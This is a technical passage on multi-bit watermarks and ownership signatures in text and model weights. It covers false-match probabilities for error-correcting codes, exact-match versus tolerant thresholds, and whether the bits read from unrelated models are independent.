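An owner who applies a key to a model gets L bits even if nobody signed the model, and a decoder that always chooses the nearest codeword will turn those bits into a message. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in text watermarks in *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking*. When they reproduced an earlier method based on a Reed–Solomon code, it detected about 97% of marked texts but also flagged more than 90% of unmarked ones. A stricter threshold did not help, because correct detections fell as fast as false ones.

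Their own method, BREW, divides a text into blocks of 31 bits. Each block holds a codeword for a six-bit message, and the code can correct seven errors. A random block is within seven bits of one particular codeword with probability

3,572,224 / 2^31 ≈ 0.17%

There are 64 codewords, so a random block is 64 times more likely to decode to some message than to one particular message, and the chance is 10.6%. A 200-token text has six full blocks. If one decodable block were enough to count as a detection, about 49% of unmarked texts would be wrongly detected as marked.

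BREW first decodes all the blocks and takes the most common message. It then uses the key to work out which codeword each block should contain, and counts the blocks that match. After Kim and colleagues replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, BREW detected 96.5% of marked texts and flagged 2% of unmarked ones. In a harder test, with a weaker mark and substitutions that shifted the blocks, it detected 71% of marked texts and flagged 11% of unmarked ones.

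BREW gets its candidate message from the text it is testing, so checking for a particular codeword does not remove the problem by itself. Kim and colleagues account for this by multiplying their bound on false positives by the number of possible messages, which raises the 0.17% for one block back to 10.6%. Most of the protection comes from requiring several blocks to agree. If at least two of six blocks had to match the same message, the bound would be about 0.3%, before allowing for shifted blocks.

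The measured rates do not carry over to signatures in weights. They depend on particular text detectors, and BREW has to try several alignments because added or deleted words move the blocks. The counting argument does carry over. Take the BCH code from the section on error correction, which stores 64 message bits in 127 and corrects ten errors. The chance that an unrelated model decodes successfully depends on how many messages the owner would accept:

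| Acceptable messages | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|
| One known message | 1.3 × 10^−24 |
| Ten million registered customers | 1.3 × 10^−17 |
| Any 64-bit message | 2.5 × 10^−5, or 1 in 40,000 |

This code is fairly safe even in the last case because most 127-bit strings are too far from any codeword to decode. But a full-length Hamming code decodes every possible string, and majority voting over an odd number of copies always produces an answer, so successful decoding with either method is no evidence that anybody signed the model.

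Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, suggest using some of the words in a text only to detect a mark and the rest to identify the user, so that adding users does not make false detections more likely. A model owner could do the same by including a block of known bits in every copy and decoding the customer number separately. For example, if 30% of 200 known bits were wrong, 140 would still match, and at least that many would match by chance in only about one in 130 million unrelated models. Customers could not find the known bits by comparing their copies, because these bits are identical in every copy, but they would use some of the weights' capacity.

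### Exact match or tolerance

*SEAL* recommends claiming ownership only if every bit matches, and argues that a high-stakes legal claim should leave no room for ambiguity. For 64 bits, it gives the false-match rate as 2^−64, or about 5 × 10^−20. It is more lenient when deciding whether one model derives from another, and compares how similar their recovered signatures are.

In SEAL's own measurements, the black-box reading of a 64-bit signature had one wrong bit in three of five language models after fine-tuning, so the owner could not have claimed those three under the exact-match rule. The rule would also have rejected the 1,024-bit signature because of its three wrong bits, although the chance that an unrelated model matches the other 1,021 is about 10^−300.

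Allowing three errors in 64 bits would have accepted all five models and raised the false-match rate to about 2 × 10^−15, which is still far too low to check by experiment. Exact matching makes more sense when the owner has to read an unknown number, but even then an error-correcting code should repair the bits first.

LineageMark needs only recognition, because each developer uses a private key to check for a claimed signature. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, at least 29 of 32 bits were correct after 4-bit quantisation. An unrelated model would do as well by chance about once in 780,000 times. Fine-tuning at the highest learning rate left seven bits wrong, a result an unrelated model would match or beat about once in 950 times. At the same bit error rate, a 32-bit signature leaves much less room for errors than a longer one.

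### Are the bits of unrelated models fair coin tosses?

The binomial test assumes that each bit read from an unrelated model is equally likely to match the signature or not, independently of the other bits. A random key can guarantee this. In HDMark, each carrier is as likely to be drawn as its negative, so each bit has an even chance of matching whatever the suspect model contains. The random key of Uchida and colleagues has the same property. Kim and colleagues apply the same reasoning to text, treating the text as fixed and the secret key as random, so the words do not have to be independent.

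A random signature also works, even if the reading is biased. If the reader finds a 1 at some position in every unrelated model, a random signature still has a one-half chance of matching there. But the owner draws the signature only once and may be unlucky. In the extreme case, every unrelated model gives the same reading. If a company in that situation assigned random signatures to ten million customers, about ten of those signatures would pass a one-in-a-million test on every unrelated model the company checked.

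The image signatures of Fernandez and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. In images without a signature, one bit came out as 1 about 95% of the time, and many bits were correlated. The researchers added a final step that removes average biases and correlations from the reader's output. The most biased bit then came out as 1 68% of the time, compared with 52% in a simulation of fair coin tosses. When they tested ten random signatures on 1.4 million ordinary images, the false-match rate agreed closely with the formula, though at rates below one in a million it was slightly lower than predicted.

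Owners of language models cannot easily repeat this check, because independently trained models are much scarcer than images. Poursiami and colleagues ran 3,600 trials with the correct key on classifiers that did not carry the signature, and 0.06%, or about two, passed a threshold meant to allow one false match in a thousand. This agrees with the formula, but so few trials cannot confirm a much stricter limit. Trying thousands of random keys on one model is easier, but it measures the average over keys and could miss a bias that affects the owner's key.

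Error-correcting codes can also break the assumption, because the bits of a codeword depend on one another. Suppose an owner embeds each of 32 message bits twice, using similar prompts for the two copies, and an unrelated model always gives the same reading for both. The 64 bits then amount to 32 independent coin tosses, and the chance of at least 51 matches rises from about one in a million to one in 3,700. The owner can avoid this by flipping a secret random selection of the 64 bits before embedding. The two copies of a message bit are then equally likely to have the same or opposite target values, and the 64 matches are independent again.
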